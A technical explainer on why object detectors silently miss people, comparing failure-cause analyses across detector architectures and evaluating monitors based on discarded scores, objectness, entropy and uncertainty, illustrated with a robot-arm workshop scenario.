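# Silent misses: how an object detector's failure to see a person can be noticed and scored

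## How a detector comes to return nothing where a person stands

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box around something in the image, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them on photographs in which human annotators have drawn the correct boxes, then use them in cars, warehouses, hospitals and surveillance systems.

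In a workshop, a ceiling camera above a robot arm might feed images to a person detector. A controller reads the detector's list of detections many times a second. If the list includes a person close to the arm, the controller slows or stops the arm. If the list is empty, the arm runs at full speed. The controller therefore treats an empty list as permission to move, whereas older protective devices halt the machine when their own signal drops out.

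A detector can return an empty list because the room is empty or because it failed to find a person who is there. That failure is called a miss, or false negative. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) write of "silent failures", in which the detector returns nothing although there is someone to find. They ran YOLOv8l, the large version of a detector from the widely deployed YOLO family, on 2,693 photographs from COCO, the standard public benchmark of everyday scenes. Annotators had marked 10,777 people in those photographs. With a minimum score of 0.5, YOLOv8l found 64.3% of them and missed roughly 3,800. The rate doesn't carry over to a workshop, since COCO has many crowds and distant figures that a ceiling camera over a robot would rarely capture. Even so, these misses came from a capable detector working on ordinary photographs.

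### From pixels to a list

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) breaks a detector's work into four steps, covering both two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN and one-stage detectors such as RetinaNet. Both start from anchors, a dense grid of template boxes in several sizes and shapes that covers the whole image.

First, a stack of network layers called the backbone turns the pixels into feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing a patch of the image. The backbone usually comes from a network already trained to classify whole images. It doesn't locate or label objects, so Miller and colleagues don't count it among the parts that can cause the detector to miss one.

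The detector next produces candidate boxes. In Faster R-CNN, a small network gives every anchor an objectness score, which rates how likely it is to contain an object of any class, and shifts the anchor's edges to fit the object. Only the highest-scoring boxes become candidates, about 1,000 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet skips this selection and treats all 163,206 anchors for the same image as candidates.

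Each candidate then passes through two more small networks. A regressor adjusts the box, and a classifier scores it for every target class and for a background class, which covers everything the detector is not supposed to report. For a person detector, a forklift and a blank wall are both background. The detector then deletes every candidate whose target-class scores all fall below the score threshold, a value that the engineer has set.

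The last step removes duplicates, because the detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one person. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, sorts the surviving boxes of a class by score, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it too heavily, and repeats with the next remaining box. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If one of them is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is 0.5. This value is the usual cut-off both for treating two boxes as duplicates and for counting a detection as having found an object.

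*LFA* (2026), a work on monitoring detectors in automated driving, uses this measure to define a miss exactly. It pairs each detection with the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5, and counts every unpaired true box as a miss. Annotators draw the true boxes, and they overlook objects too, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows by re-checking several benchmarks, including COCO. People also disagree about which of the resulting cases should be called misses. A person whose detected box overlaps the true box by only 0.45 counts as missed, even though the detector reported a box and the robot would stop. The term "silent miss" is narrower and covers only misses where nothing in the output indicates a problem.

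### A person at 0.22

Suppose a technician in a dark jacket kneels behind the arm's pedestal, with only her head and one shoulder in view. The detector proposes several candidate boxes on or near her. The best one fits well, with an overlap of 0.7, but the classifier gives it 0.22 for person and 0.74 for background. The detector deletes it because its person score is below the 0.30 threshold. The detector also deletes the other candidates on her, which scored even lower, so no boxes remain for duplicate removal. The controller receives an empty list, and the arm keeps its speed.

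An hour later she has gone home, and the controller receives another empty list, identical to the first. The detector held the 0.22 for a few milliseconds, then discarded it along with its box.

The opposite error, a false detection, gives an engineer coordinates and a score to work with. When a coat on a hook gets a person score of 0.41, the arm stops for no reason, which wastes time. But the engineer can log the box, raise the threshold, check whether the "person" ever moves, or pass that corner of the image to a slower and better classifier. A miss produces no coordinates or score to check, so a log built from the detector's output will record false detections like the coat but not the technician the detector missed.

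The usual measures of calibration error have the same asymmetry. A detector's scores are calibrated if, say, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, and these measures average only over the boxes that the detector reports. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, point out that a detector can therefore do well on such a measure by discarding nearly every box, since objects without a box are left out of the average. Their replacement averages over the true objects and gives an object with no box the full penalty of 1. This works on a test set but not in the workshop, where nobody has a list of the true objects.

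### Five ways to lose an object

Most error analysis starts from the detector's output. Miller and colleagues instead went inside and asked which component had lost the object. For that they needed every candidate box, before and after the regressor had adjusted it, with its full list of scores. Their algorithm takes one missed object at a time and works through these checks, with 0.5 as the bar for overlap and 0.3 as the score threshold:

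1. Look for adjusted boxes that overlap the object by at least 0.5. If there are none, go to check 4.
2. See whether any of those well-placed boxes scored 0.3 or more for the correct class. If one did, a correct detection existed and duplicate removal deleted it. Miller and colleagues call this "classifier calibration"; a plainer name is suppression by a worse box.
3. See whether any of them scored 0.3 or more for some other target class. If so, the cause is confusion between classes. If not, it is background classification.
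4. Look for candidates that overlapped the object before the regressor touched them. If there are any, the regressor pulled a good box off the object. If there are none, no candidate ever covered it, and the proposal step is at fault.

Non-maximum suppression can discard a good box and keep a worse one. For example, one box might cover the top 45% of a man's outline and score 0.8, while a better box covers the top 80% and scores 0.6. The overlap between the two boxes is 0.56, so non-maximum suppression treats them as duplicates and keeps the one with the higher score. That box has an overlap of only 0.45 with the man, so he counts as missed.

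The kneeling technician's case ends at check 3. A box fit her well, but neither person nor any other class scored at least 0.3, so the miss is classed as background classification. That name slightly overstates the test, because the algorithm requires only that every target class stay under the threshold, not that the background score be high. A person who scores 0.29 gets the same label as one who scores 0.002. These cases are very different for anyone who hopes to catch misses by going back to the deleted scores, but Miller and colleagues' counts do not separate them.

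They ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with a ResNet-50 backbone, on four sets of images. The first was 4,952 photographs from COCO, which has 80 classes of object. The second, ExDark, was 7,363 photographs from the internet, all in poor light, with people among its 12 classes. The third was 2,400 images of books, bottles and cups from iCubWorld, which a humanoid robot filmed while a human turned the objects in front of it. The fourth, the closest to a robot at work, was 5,384 images from the cameras of CSIRO Data61, a robot team that explored underground sites in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The robots had to find "survivors", backpacks, fire extinguishers, drills and a few other things. The researchers trained both detectors on about 28,000 of the team's own images for this set and on COCO for the other three.

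On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of all objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. (A second table in the same paper gives 30.0% for what should be the same Faster R-CNN. The raw count, 10,464 misses among 36,335 objects, agrees with 28.8%, and the paper does not explain the other figure.) Miller and colleagues assign the misses on the two sets of internet photographs as follows:

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
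|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| No candidate on the object | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Confusion between classes | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Suppression by a worse box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

So in most cases the detector had a good box on the object but discarded it because of its score. The regressor causes few of the misses. The gap between the two detectors follows from their design. Faster R-CNN filters out background twice, so it loses some objects at the proposal step that RetinaNet loses at the classifier. Miller and colleagues connect the result with a known difficulty in training, that background vastly outnumbers everything else. COCO has about seven labelled objects per image, while RetinaNet sorts 163,206 candidates per image, almost all of which are background.

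When the researchers replaced ResNet-50 with two larger backbones, Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO fell from 30.0% to 27.6% (according to the second table), but the share of misses attributed to background classification stayed between 58% and 59%.

The mix of causes did change on the robot images, in two different directions. On iCubWorld, with its odd viewing angles, confusion between classes became the main cause of misses. Its share rose by 44.2 points for Faster R-CNN and 54.6 points for RetinaNet compared with COCO. Underground, background classification accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's, but it did not lose more objects than on COCO. Faster R-CNN missed only 17.2% of the objects underground, so it lost about 14 in every 100 objects to background classification, against about 17 on COCO. For RetinaNet the numbers are about 16 and 25. The share was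 high underground because the other causes shrank almost to nothing, perhaps because the team had trained on images from its own robots. A workshop with a fixed camera and a detector tuned to the site resembles the underground set more than it resembles COCO, so background classification is the cause to expect there, though this is an extrapolation. All these figures pool every class, so none measures misses of people alone.

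Miller and colleagues also sorted the COCO misses with TIDE, a 2020 error-analysis tool that works from the output alone, which gives a rough idea of how many misses are silent. TIDE classed 47.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 51.9% of RetinaNet's as "missed", meaning that the output did not contain even a faulty box for the object. Another 41.6% and 39.5%, respectively, had a badly placed box, some with the right class and some with a wrong one. A controller that stops for any person box, however badly placed, would stop for part of this group. These misses were mostly due to the classifier rather than the regressor, for instance because a well-placed box had existed but was discarded in favor of a worse one.

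Every time Faster R-CNN missed an object by classifying it as background, its proposal step had already put a candidate box on that object. Miller and colleagues therefore suggested using objectness as an alarm signal.

### Detectors since 2022

These 2022 results cover detectors that start from anchors. Miller and colleagues left anchor-free and transformer detectors to future work. Many newer designs have dropped anchors, and some have also dropped duplicate removal.

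Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *SparseVoxelDet*, count the causes of misses in a detector that has no anchors but still removes duplicates. It looks for small drones through an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so the task is very different from detecting people in a workshop. At a threshold of 0.25, it missed 15,215 of 121,982 labelled drones. In 67.6% of the misses, a good box existed but scored too low. In 21.7%, a box cleared the threshold but was poorly placed, which is unsurprising for targets that can be a dozen pixels across. In 8.7%, duplicate removal deleted the right box. Only 302 drones, 2.0% of the misses, had no candidate at any score, and the researchers found that the sensor had recorded nothing inside any of their labelled boxes. These causes don't exactly match Miller and colleagues' five, but low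 scores are the most common cause here too, on a different sensor and architecture. The network practically always had a candidate where the sensor had recorded something.

YOLO26 lets its user choose whether to run a separate step that removes duplicate detections. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper, describes two output branches. The default branch is trained to produce one box per object, so it doesn't need that step, and it returns at most 300 detections per image. The optional branch produces 8,400 candidates and runs non-maximum suppression on them, which takes longer and is usually slightly more accurate. The paper also describes a cause of misses that arises in training. Earlier YOLO versions learn to recognise an object from grid points that fall inside its box. An object smaller than the grid spacing may contain no grid point, in which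 case the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when choosing grid points and leaves them at their true size for everything else. This matters for a pedestrian far down a road, but less for a person within reach of a robot arm, who fills far more of the image than the 8 pixels between points on YOLOv8's finest grid.

Transformer detectors depart further from the four steps. The first of them, DETR, appeared in 2020. It replaces anchors and the proposal network with a fixed set of object queries, typically several hundred vectors learned in training. The queries pass through a series of layers, where each one draws information from the image and from the other queries. Each query then yields one box with a probability for every class and for "no object". Training pairs every true object with exactly one query and teaches the network to output "no object" for the rest,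 even those whose boxes fit an object well.

This changes the meaning of a low score. Park and colleagues worked out which score minimises the training loss for a query that has probability P of being the one paired with the object. In the simple case of a single object, the best total score over the target classes is

P / (P + w(1 − P)),

where w is the reduced weight that training puts on background errors, for example 0.1. A query with an even chance of the pairing should give 0.91. One with a 3% chance should give about 0.24, close to the technician's 0.22. And that can happen in an image where a person stands in plain view, because another query is almost certain to get the pairing. When Park and colleagues examined four transformer detectors on COCO, the scores of the unpaired queries clustered near zero while many of their boxes fitted real objects well. So a well-placed box with a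 low score has two explanations. It may be the network's best attempt at a person it can barely make out, or it may be a spare copy of a person it has found. Nothing in the box itself tells an engineer which.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe in *MDS-DETR* how the spare copies get their low scores. Self-attention, the exchange between queries, learns to remove duplicates inside the network. This is difficult because DETR treats its queries as an unordered set, so two identical queries must come out identical even though only one of them should be kept. To address this, Lee and colleagues sort the queries by score and let each one attend only to those ranked above it. They also name "low recall", meaning that it produces misses, as a standing weakness of one-to-one pairing.

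Detectors have kept the threshold through all these changes. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) counts the errors of RT-DETR R18, a small and fast transformer detector without duplicate removal, on COCO with all its classes. Of 36,781 objects, it missed 11,206 at a threshold of 0.3, 17,184 at 0.5 and 22,606 at 0.7. The network and the images stayed the same, so the threshold alone accounts for the 11,400 additional misses between 0.3 and 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 also raised the number of false boxes from 1,128 to 26,296. The paper proposes an extra module that reduces misses by 2,736 at a threshold of 0.3, but the module also generally raises scores. When each version uses the threshold that best balances its own misses against its own false boxes, the module reduces misses by only 246. A claim that a new detector misses fewer people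 therefore means little without the threshold used.

Other evidence on misses in transformers comes from individual images. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs images from DETR's internal state at successive stages. In these reconstructions, a bicycle and some potted plants that DETR failed to report fade from one stage to the next. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) examines misses by Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that takes the names of its target classes as text. It attributes one miss to a similar object in the image and another to the surroundings, a corkboard. *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) cites earlier findings that DETR reported more false boxes in crowds than convolutional detectors did. The earlier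 researchers blamed poor separation of pedestrians from background. This would produce misses as readily as false boxes, but they counted only false boxes.

Confusion between classes and background classification, two causes in the 2022 scheme, still apply to detectors that have no separate step for removing duplicates. The first requires a detector with several classes, so it cannot occur in one that detects only people. For the second, DETR even has an explicit "no object" class. Suppression by a worse box almost disappears as a separate cause. A well-placed box with a person score above the threshold goes straight onto the list, so check 2 has almost nothing to find. It could still catch a box that fell outside a cap such as YOLO26's 300, or two people so close together that a single box covers both and can count for only one. But suppression still happens inside self-attention, and it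 can presumably still go wrong. If every query on a real person is suppressed, the algorithm will report background classification, and the largest category in the 2022 figures would then include a failure that used to be counted separately.

Check 4 fits DETR worst, because it compares boxes before and after one adjustment, while DETR adjusts its boxes in layer after layer. Park and colleagues read boxes and scores out of the middle layers by applying the network's final output stage to them, so one could compare neighbouring layers, but the result would depend on the choice of layers. Some later transformer detectors start from a ranked set of proposals, so for them one can again ask whether any proposal covered the person.

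## The view that the detector's discarded scores reveal the miss

A detector that misses someone has usually computed a good box around that person first. Miller and colleagues found that, after the regressor and classifier had run, Faster R-CNN still had at least one well-placed box for 77.5% of the COCO objects it missed, and RetinaNet for 94.0%. Similarly, the drone detector SparseVoxelDet had a candidate for 98.0% of the drones it missed.

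In most cases, the detector computes evidence of the miss and then discards it. On one view, engineers should keep the discarded scores and use them to trigger an alarm. This takes little extra computation because the detector has already done most of it, and the simpler versions need no second sensor or new training. The alarm is based on the same image in which the detector reported nothing, and it usually gives a location. Several kinds of discarded score can be used, though they are more alike than they look.

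### Warnings below the threshold

The simplest monitor uses two thresholds. The engineer keeps 0.30 as the score a box needs to count as a detection, and adds a lower value, say 0.10, for a warning. The monitor takes the scored candidate boxes and the reported list, and then works through four steps:

1. Keep every candidate whose person score lies between 0.10 and 0.30.
2. Delete those that overlap a reported person by 0.5 or more.
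3. Remove duplicates among the rest by non-maximum suppression.
4. Raise an alarm if any box remains inside the zone around the arm.

The technician behind the pedestal scores 0.22, which sets off this alarm. A detection threshold of 0.10 would find her just as well, but the scheme lets the controller treat the two kinds of box differently, for example by stopping the arm for a detection and only slowing it for a warning.

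The second step matters most for transformer detectors, which also give low scores to duplicate boxes for a person they have already found. A duplicate should have a high-scoring box next to it, so a low-scoring box that stands alone is more suspicious. But if the technician kneels close against a colleague whom the detector has found, her box may overlap his by more than 0.5, and the monitor then deletes the warning along with the duplicates.

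Choosing the lower threshold is harder. In the RT-DETR counts from COCO, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 halved the misses but multiplied the false boxes by 23, and a warning threshold is lower still. The number of candidates makes this worse, since RetinaNet scores 163,206 of them per image. If each candidate on an empty floor had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0.10, the monitor would collect about 0.16 stray boxes per image, or more than one per second at ten images a second. Real strays come in clusters, because neighbouring boxes cover almost the same pixels. They also persist, so the coat on its hook will trigger the warning in every image until somebody moves it.

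An engineer also cannot copy the thresholds from one detector to another. Park and colleagues varied the threshold on four transformer detectors and scored each setting with their calibration measure, which also counts missed objects. The best threshold was around 0.3 for most of them but around 0.5 for UP-DETR. In an example from another detector, Cal-DETR, a threshold of 0.1 kept duplicate boxes, 0.9 discarded nearly everything, including a correct box with a middling score, and 0.27 gave a sensible list.

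### Objectness where there is no box

A warning box still depends on the person score, which is the output that failed. Objectness provides a second check from a different part of the detector. In Faster R-CNN, the proposal network produces it. Some YOLO versions also compute it and multiply it by the class score, so a place with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.2 ends up at 0.18. An engineer who reads the two scores before the multiplication can tell that the network found an object there but did not recognise it as a person.

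*Seeing What Is Not There* (2017) describes how to use such a map to raise an alarm. The method takes a heat map of where objects should be and a second map that is 0 inside every reported box and 1 everywhere else. It combines the two point by point, leaving only places without a box, and selects the regions that score above a set threshold. The paper's heat map is based on context, meaning what surrounds a place in a street-view panorama. Using objectness instead gives the procedure that Miller and colleagues suggest, which treats high objectness without a detection as a possible miss.

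They support the suggestion by claiming that in all the cases where Faster R-CNN missed an object by classifying it as background, its proposal network "performed this task reliably", meaning that it separated objects from background. If this were a measured result, an objectness alarm would catch more than half of all misses on COCO.

By definition, every miss assigned to background classification had a candidate that the proposal network kept. The algorithm uses this category only if a well-placed box exists, and in Faster R-CNN every box comes from a kept candidate. The misses without such a candidate, 20.0% of the total on COCO, go into a different category. Across the two categories, the proposal network kept a usable candidate for about three in four misses.

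It is also easy for a candidate to be kept, because the network keeps about 1,000 per image, for about seven labelled objects. A person whose box ranks 990th counts as a success, though the boxes ranked above hers may be on chair backs, shadows and patches of wall. By that standard, an alarm that sounded for all 1,000 candidates would also be "reliable". Miller and colleagues don't report how high the objectness was on the missed objects, or how often it was equally high in places where the detector had missed nothing. Without the second figure, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate.

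A defender can answer that the paper only proposes that objectness "may be a meaningful input" to a warning system, and that the existence of a candidate box still matters because no alarm of this kind could work without one. A real alarm would also use the objectness score itself, not just whether a box survived. And a monitor in a workshop can ignore most of the thousand boxes from the start, because it needs only those near the arm and of roughly human size. These points make the idea worth testing. A simple test would record the highest objectness outside the reported boxes in images with a missed person and in images without one, then measure how well the two sets of scores separate.

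The closest evidence on ranking is discouraging for ordinary proposal networks. In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a standard proposal network on 20 of COCO's classes and tested how well it found objects from the other 60. Average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for overlap between box and object, was 32.2% for the top 1,000 boxes but only 7.4% for the top 10. Most of what the network found was therefore far down the list, among boxes that an alarm would have to ignore to keep its false-alarm rate tolerable.

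Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness to training, which treats everything without a label as background, including real objects whose class nobody annotated. The network therefore learns to recognise the labelled classes rather than objects in general. This is a serious problem for a monitor beside a person detector. If people are the only labelled class, "object" and "person" mean the same thing in training, so the monitor learns the same task from the same labels as the detector it is supposed to check.

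Their Object Localization Network (OLN) avoids the question of whether a region is an object. Its first stage predicts centerness, which measures how near a location lies to the middle of a labelled object. The second stage predicts how much the resulting box overlaps the object. The objectness score is the geometric mean of the two:

s = √(c · b),

where c is the predicted centerness and b the predicted overlap. In training, the first stage uses only anchors that overlap some labelled object by more than 0.3. It never receives an explicit example of background, so it has no occasion to learn that an unlabelled object is one.

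On the 60 unfamiliar classes, OLN reached an average recall of 17.7% with 10 boxes and 45.1% with 1,000. When Kim and colleagues added an object-or-background classifier to both stages, recall at 10 boxes fell to 13.3%. They also gave an ordinary Faster R-CNN an unfair advantage by removing all unfamiliar objects from its background examples, which raised its recall at 10 boxes from 11.7% to 13.3%, still well short of OLN's 17.7%.

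Recall doesn't account for false boxes, so a test on robot images is more useful here. The researchers labelled all 1,277 objects in 109 frames of robots handling cluttered bins, so they could compute average precision, which drops when false boxes rank above true ones. At an overlap of 0.5, OLN scored 47.1 and the standard proposal network 28.1. Some of OLN's remaining errors were boxes on parts of objects, such as the head and the handle of a cleaning brush.

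OLN still learns only from labelled objects, and *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) argues that this leaves it with an implicit bias towards them. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, first search each image for background regions, then train the proposal network to find no objects there. That could remove some false alarms on walls and floors. Transformer detectors can also have a class-free objectness. The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) describes one such detector, PROB, which learns the probability of an object separately from the probability of each class.

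None of these networks is meant to find missed people, and two problems limit how far their results apply to the workshop. First, the gains come from unfamiliar classes, whereas the 20 classes OLN trained on included people. A person under a tarpaulin or folded behind a pedestal may resemble an unfamiliar object closely enough to benefit, but none of these papers measures this. Second, a class-agnostic network responds to objects of any class. A person detector reports no trolleys, so every trolley in the room has high objectness and no box. The score may even rank a trolley above a missed person. If OLN gave a trolley in full view a centerness and an overlap of 0.9 each, the trolley would score 0.9, whereas the half-hidden technician with 0.8 and 0.45 would score 0.6. A detector with many classes would help here, since its trolley box would account for the trolley.

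### Entropy of the class scores

A third monitor looks at how the classifier has divided its probability among the classes. When a candidate gets almost all of its probability on background, the classifier has made a clear decision. When the probability is spread out, the decision was close, and a close decision for background might be a miss. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes, background included. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it can be at most ln 3, about 1.10.

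Take a detector with a score threshold of 0.5 and two candidates that both lose to background. The first has 0.55 for background, 0.40 for person and 0.05 for everything else:

H = 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.85 nats.

The second box has scores of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, which give an entropy of about 0.11 nats. The detector deletes both boxes, so neither appears in its output. An alarm threshold of 0.5 nats would separate them. It would also flag the technician, whose scores of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 give about 0.68 nats.

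This looks like new information, but for a detector that only looks for people it isn't. Such a detector has one score p per box, and background gets the remainder, so

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is ln((1 − p)/p), which is positive whenever p is below 0.5. If the score threshold is 0.5 or less, entropy therefore rises with the score over the range where misses occur. In that range, a box has an entropy above 0.325 nats exactly when its score is above 0.10, so an alarm set at that entropy gives the same catches and false alarms as a warning threshold of 0.10 on the score. Entropy and score would trace the same curve on a graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate.

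With several classes, the two alarms can give different results, though the difference isn't always helpful. A candidate with 0.49 for forklift, 0.49 for pallet truck and 0.02 for person has an entropy of 0.78 nats, higher than the technician's. The entropy alarm sounds because the detector is unsure which vehicle it has found, although there is hardly any evidence of a person. But confusion between classes may also be a clue, since a worker carrying a large box could get moderate scores for several classes and a good score for none. An engineer can isolate the relevant confusion by summing the probabilities of all the classes that people get mistaken for, but that sum is again a score with a threshold.

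### Uncertainty over a region

All the monitors described so far work on candidate boxes. A monitor can also compute uncertainty at every point of the image and pool it over a region, such as the floor around the arm. This approach is most developed for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. A segmentation network has no boxes or proposals to lose, but it can still miss a pedestrian by labeling all of the pedestrian's pixels as road.

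Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, count a person as missed if none of the person's pixels is labelled "human". They trace part of the problem to the usual decision rule, which gives each pixel its most probable class. People fill very few pixels in street scenes, so the network learns that any given pixel is unlikely to be human, and the rule labels a faint pedestrian as road. They describe an alternative, the maximum-likelihood rule, which divides each class's probability by its prior (how often the class occurs at that position in the training images) and picks the class with the largest result.

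Suppose a network gives a pixel a probability of 0.10 for human and 0.90 for road, at a position where 1% of training pixels were human and 40% were road. The usual rule chooses road. Dividing each probability by the class's frequency at that position gives 10 for human and 2.25 for road, so the maximum-likelihood rule chooses human. With only two classes, where f is the probability of human and q is its prior, f/q exceeds (1 − f)/(1 − q) exactly when f exceeds q. The rule then labels a pixel human whenever the network gives human a higher probability than its prior at that position.

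This rule also lowers the threshold, but by an amount that varies with position. On a workshop floor, the threshold would be fairly high in the doorway, where people walk all day, and very low behind the pedestal, where almost nobody goes. That helps in the technician's case, but it also means the rule is most easily triggered where a person is least likely to be.

Rottmann and colleagues compared the rules on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, using two segmentation networks. With both networks, the maximum-likelihood rule left fewer people entirely undetected and covered more of each person it found, but it also lowered precision, so a larger share of what it labelled human was something else. They therefore propose using its output alongside the normal segmentation, as a map of places where the network might have overlooked someone. They leave methods that find misses without too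 many false positives to future work.

Their more general version assigns a penalty to each kind of confusion and picks the class with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty for calling a person "road" is 20 times the penalty for calling road "person", the rule labels a pixel "person" as soon as the probability of that class passes 1/21, about 0.05. Someone has to choose that ratio, and Rottmann and colleagues note that this raises ethical problems. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, nobody chooses the ratio because the class frequencies determine it.

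The same work's results on pooled entropy are about false detections, though they are sometimes easy to misread as evidence that pooled entropy reveals misses. The method averages the entropy of the pixels inside each predicted segment and tests how well that average separates real segments from spurious ones. It can't score a missed person, who has no predicted segment. On Cityscapes, with the stronger network, the average alone reached an AUROC of 78%, and adding further measures, such as the shape of the segment, raised it to 88%. AUROC is the chance that a random failure ranks above a random non-failure, so guessing gives 50%.

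For misses, the engineer must fix the regions in advance, and their size is hard to choose. If the technician's head and shoulder cover 400 of the 10,000 pixels in a zone and have an average entropy of 0.6, while the rest average 0.02, the average for the whole zone is only 0.043. Smaller regions would dilute the high entropy less, but there would be more of them, and each one could raise a false alarm.

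Disagreement between several predictions is a more promising quantity to pool, because it can't be computed from a single score. The engineer runs the network several times with random parts switched off, or runs several separately trained networks, and compares the results. The usual measure is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Five runs that all give a candidate 0.22 for person have a mutual information of 0. Four runs at 0.05 and one at 0.90 also average 0.22, so no threshold on the average could separate the two cases, but their mutual information is about 0.30 nats.

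Repeated runs of a real detector may not disagree where it misses a person. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) plots the mutual information of the objectness score, a measure of this disagreement, over whole images. It was very low across the entire background and high only on objects, peaking at their centres. The paper explains that objectness is the only output trained on background as well as objects, and since most of any image is background, the network becomes very confident there. A missed person could stand out on such a map only if the network still treated her differently from the background. If it confidently classifies her as background, every run will give her a low objectness score and the map will not reveal the miss.

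Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, built an uncertainty map specifically to find missed objects, in driving. Their detectors use laser scans, in one version together with camera images, and divide the ground around the car into a grid seen from above. Normally each cell gets one probability per class that an object's centre lies there. Durasov and colleagues have the network output two numbers instead, α for the evidence in favour and β for the evidence against, both at least 1. The probability p and the uncertainty u are then

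p = α / (α + β) and u = 1 / (α + β).

One run gives both, which avoids the expense of sampling.

On this view, a cell with a missed object should combine a low probability with a high uncertainty. But the uncertainty u equals p/α, where p is the probability and α is at least 1, so it can never exceed the probability. The method looks for misses in cells with a probability under 5%, because the detector never draws a box for those, and their uncertainty must also be under 0.05. A cell about which the network knew nothing would have a probability and an uncertainty of 0.5, so it wouldn't be among them. Within this group, the uncertainty can still distinguish cells that a threshold on p would treat alike. With α at 1 and β at 24, the probability and the uncertainty are both 0.04. With α at 10 and β at 240, the probability is the same, but there is ten times as much evidence behind it and the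 uncertainty is 0.004.

To use the distinction, Durasov and colleagues train a small additional network on the low-probability cells. The network uses each cell's internal features, probability and uncertainty to estimate whether the detector missed an object there. The method is therefore a hybrid, because it relies partly on a network trained on internal features. For each scene, it picks the 15 places most likely to contain a missed object, and a place counts as a hit if a missed object lies within 2 metres, or 4 metres in a looser version. Durasov and colleagues report an improvement of about 5% over the same procedure with other uncertainty measures, such as entropy, dropout and ensembles of networks.

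The method flags 15 places in every scene, whether the detector missed ten cars or none, so it can rank likely misses but can't show whether there were any. A ranking suits its purpose, which is to help human annotators decide where to look when they check automatic labels. A robot controller would need a score that stays low when the detector has missed nobody.

Durasov and colleagues also average the uncertainty over a whole scene to recognise scenes unlike those in training. Plain entropy had an average AUROC of 0.44 at this, slightly worse than guessing, against 0.57 for an ensemble and 0.66 for their own measure. The task isn't detecting misses, but the result is a reason for caution about averaging entropy over large areas that are mostly background. Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023), in *EvCenterNet*, apply evidential uncertainty to ordinary camera images and use it to focus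 the detector more on its most uncertain points. They report better precision, which concerns false detections more than misses.

### Reliability from all the queries at once

In a transformer detector, the discarded scores come from object queries, and Park and colleagues use the full set of queries to estimate how far to trust the detector's output on an image. They observed that when the detector handles an image well, one query per object gains score from layer to layer while the scores of the others fall towards zero. When it handles an image badly, the leading query's score does not rise and the others stay level or rise slowly, so the gap between them is narrower.

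Their measure, ContrastiveConf, computes that gap:

ContrastiveConf = Conf⁺ − λ · Conf⁻.

Conf⁺ is the average score of the boxes the detector reports, taking each box's highest score for any target class. Conf⁻ is the same average over the boxes it discards. The weight λ makes up for the discarded boxes' low scores, and values from 5 to 10 worked best on COCO. Park and colleagues separated reported from discarded boxes using the threshold with the lowest calibration error per true object on 1,000 COCO images. They then tested four detectors on 4,000 other COCO images, and on Cityscapes with and without artificial fog.

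An image's true reliability was the average precision computed on that image alone. The table gives the range, across the four detectors, of each measure's correlation with that value. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation.

| Measure | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported boxes only (Conf⁺) | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
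| Discarded boxes only (Conf⁻) | −0.57 to −0.64 | −0.35 to −0.39 | −0.25 to −0.32 |
| ContrastiveConf | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| ContrastiveConf with the true pairing | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

The second row is the best evidence in this group of papers that discarded scores are informative. On COCO, for all four detectors, the discarded boxes predicted the quality of the detector's output better than the boxes it kept. High discarded scores went with poor results, as the theory predicts.

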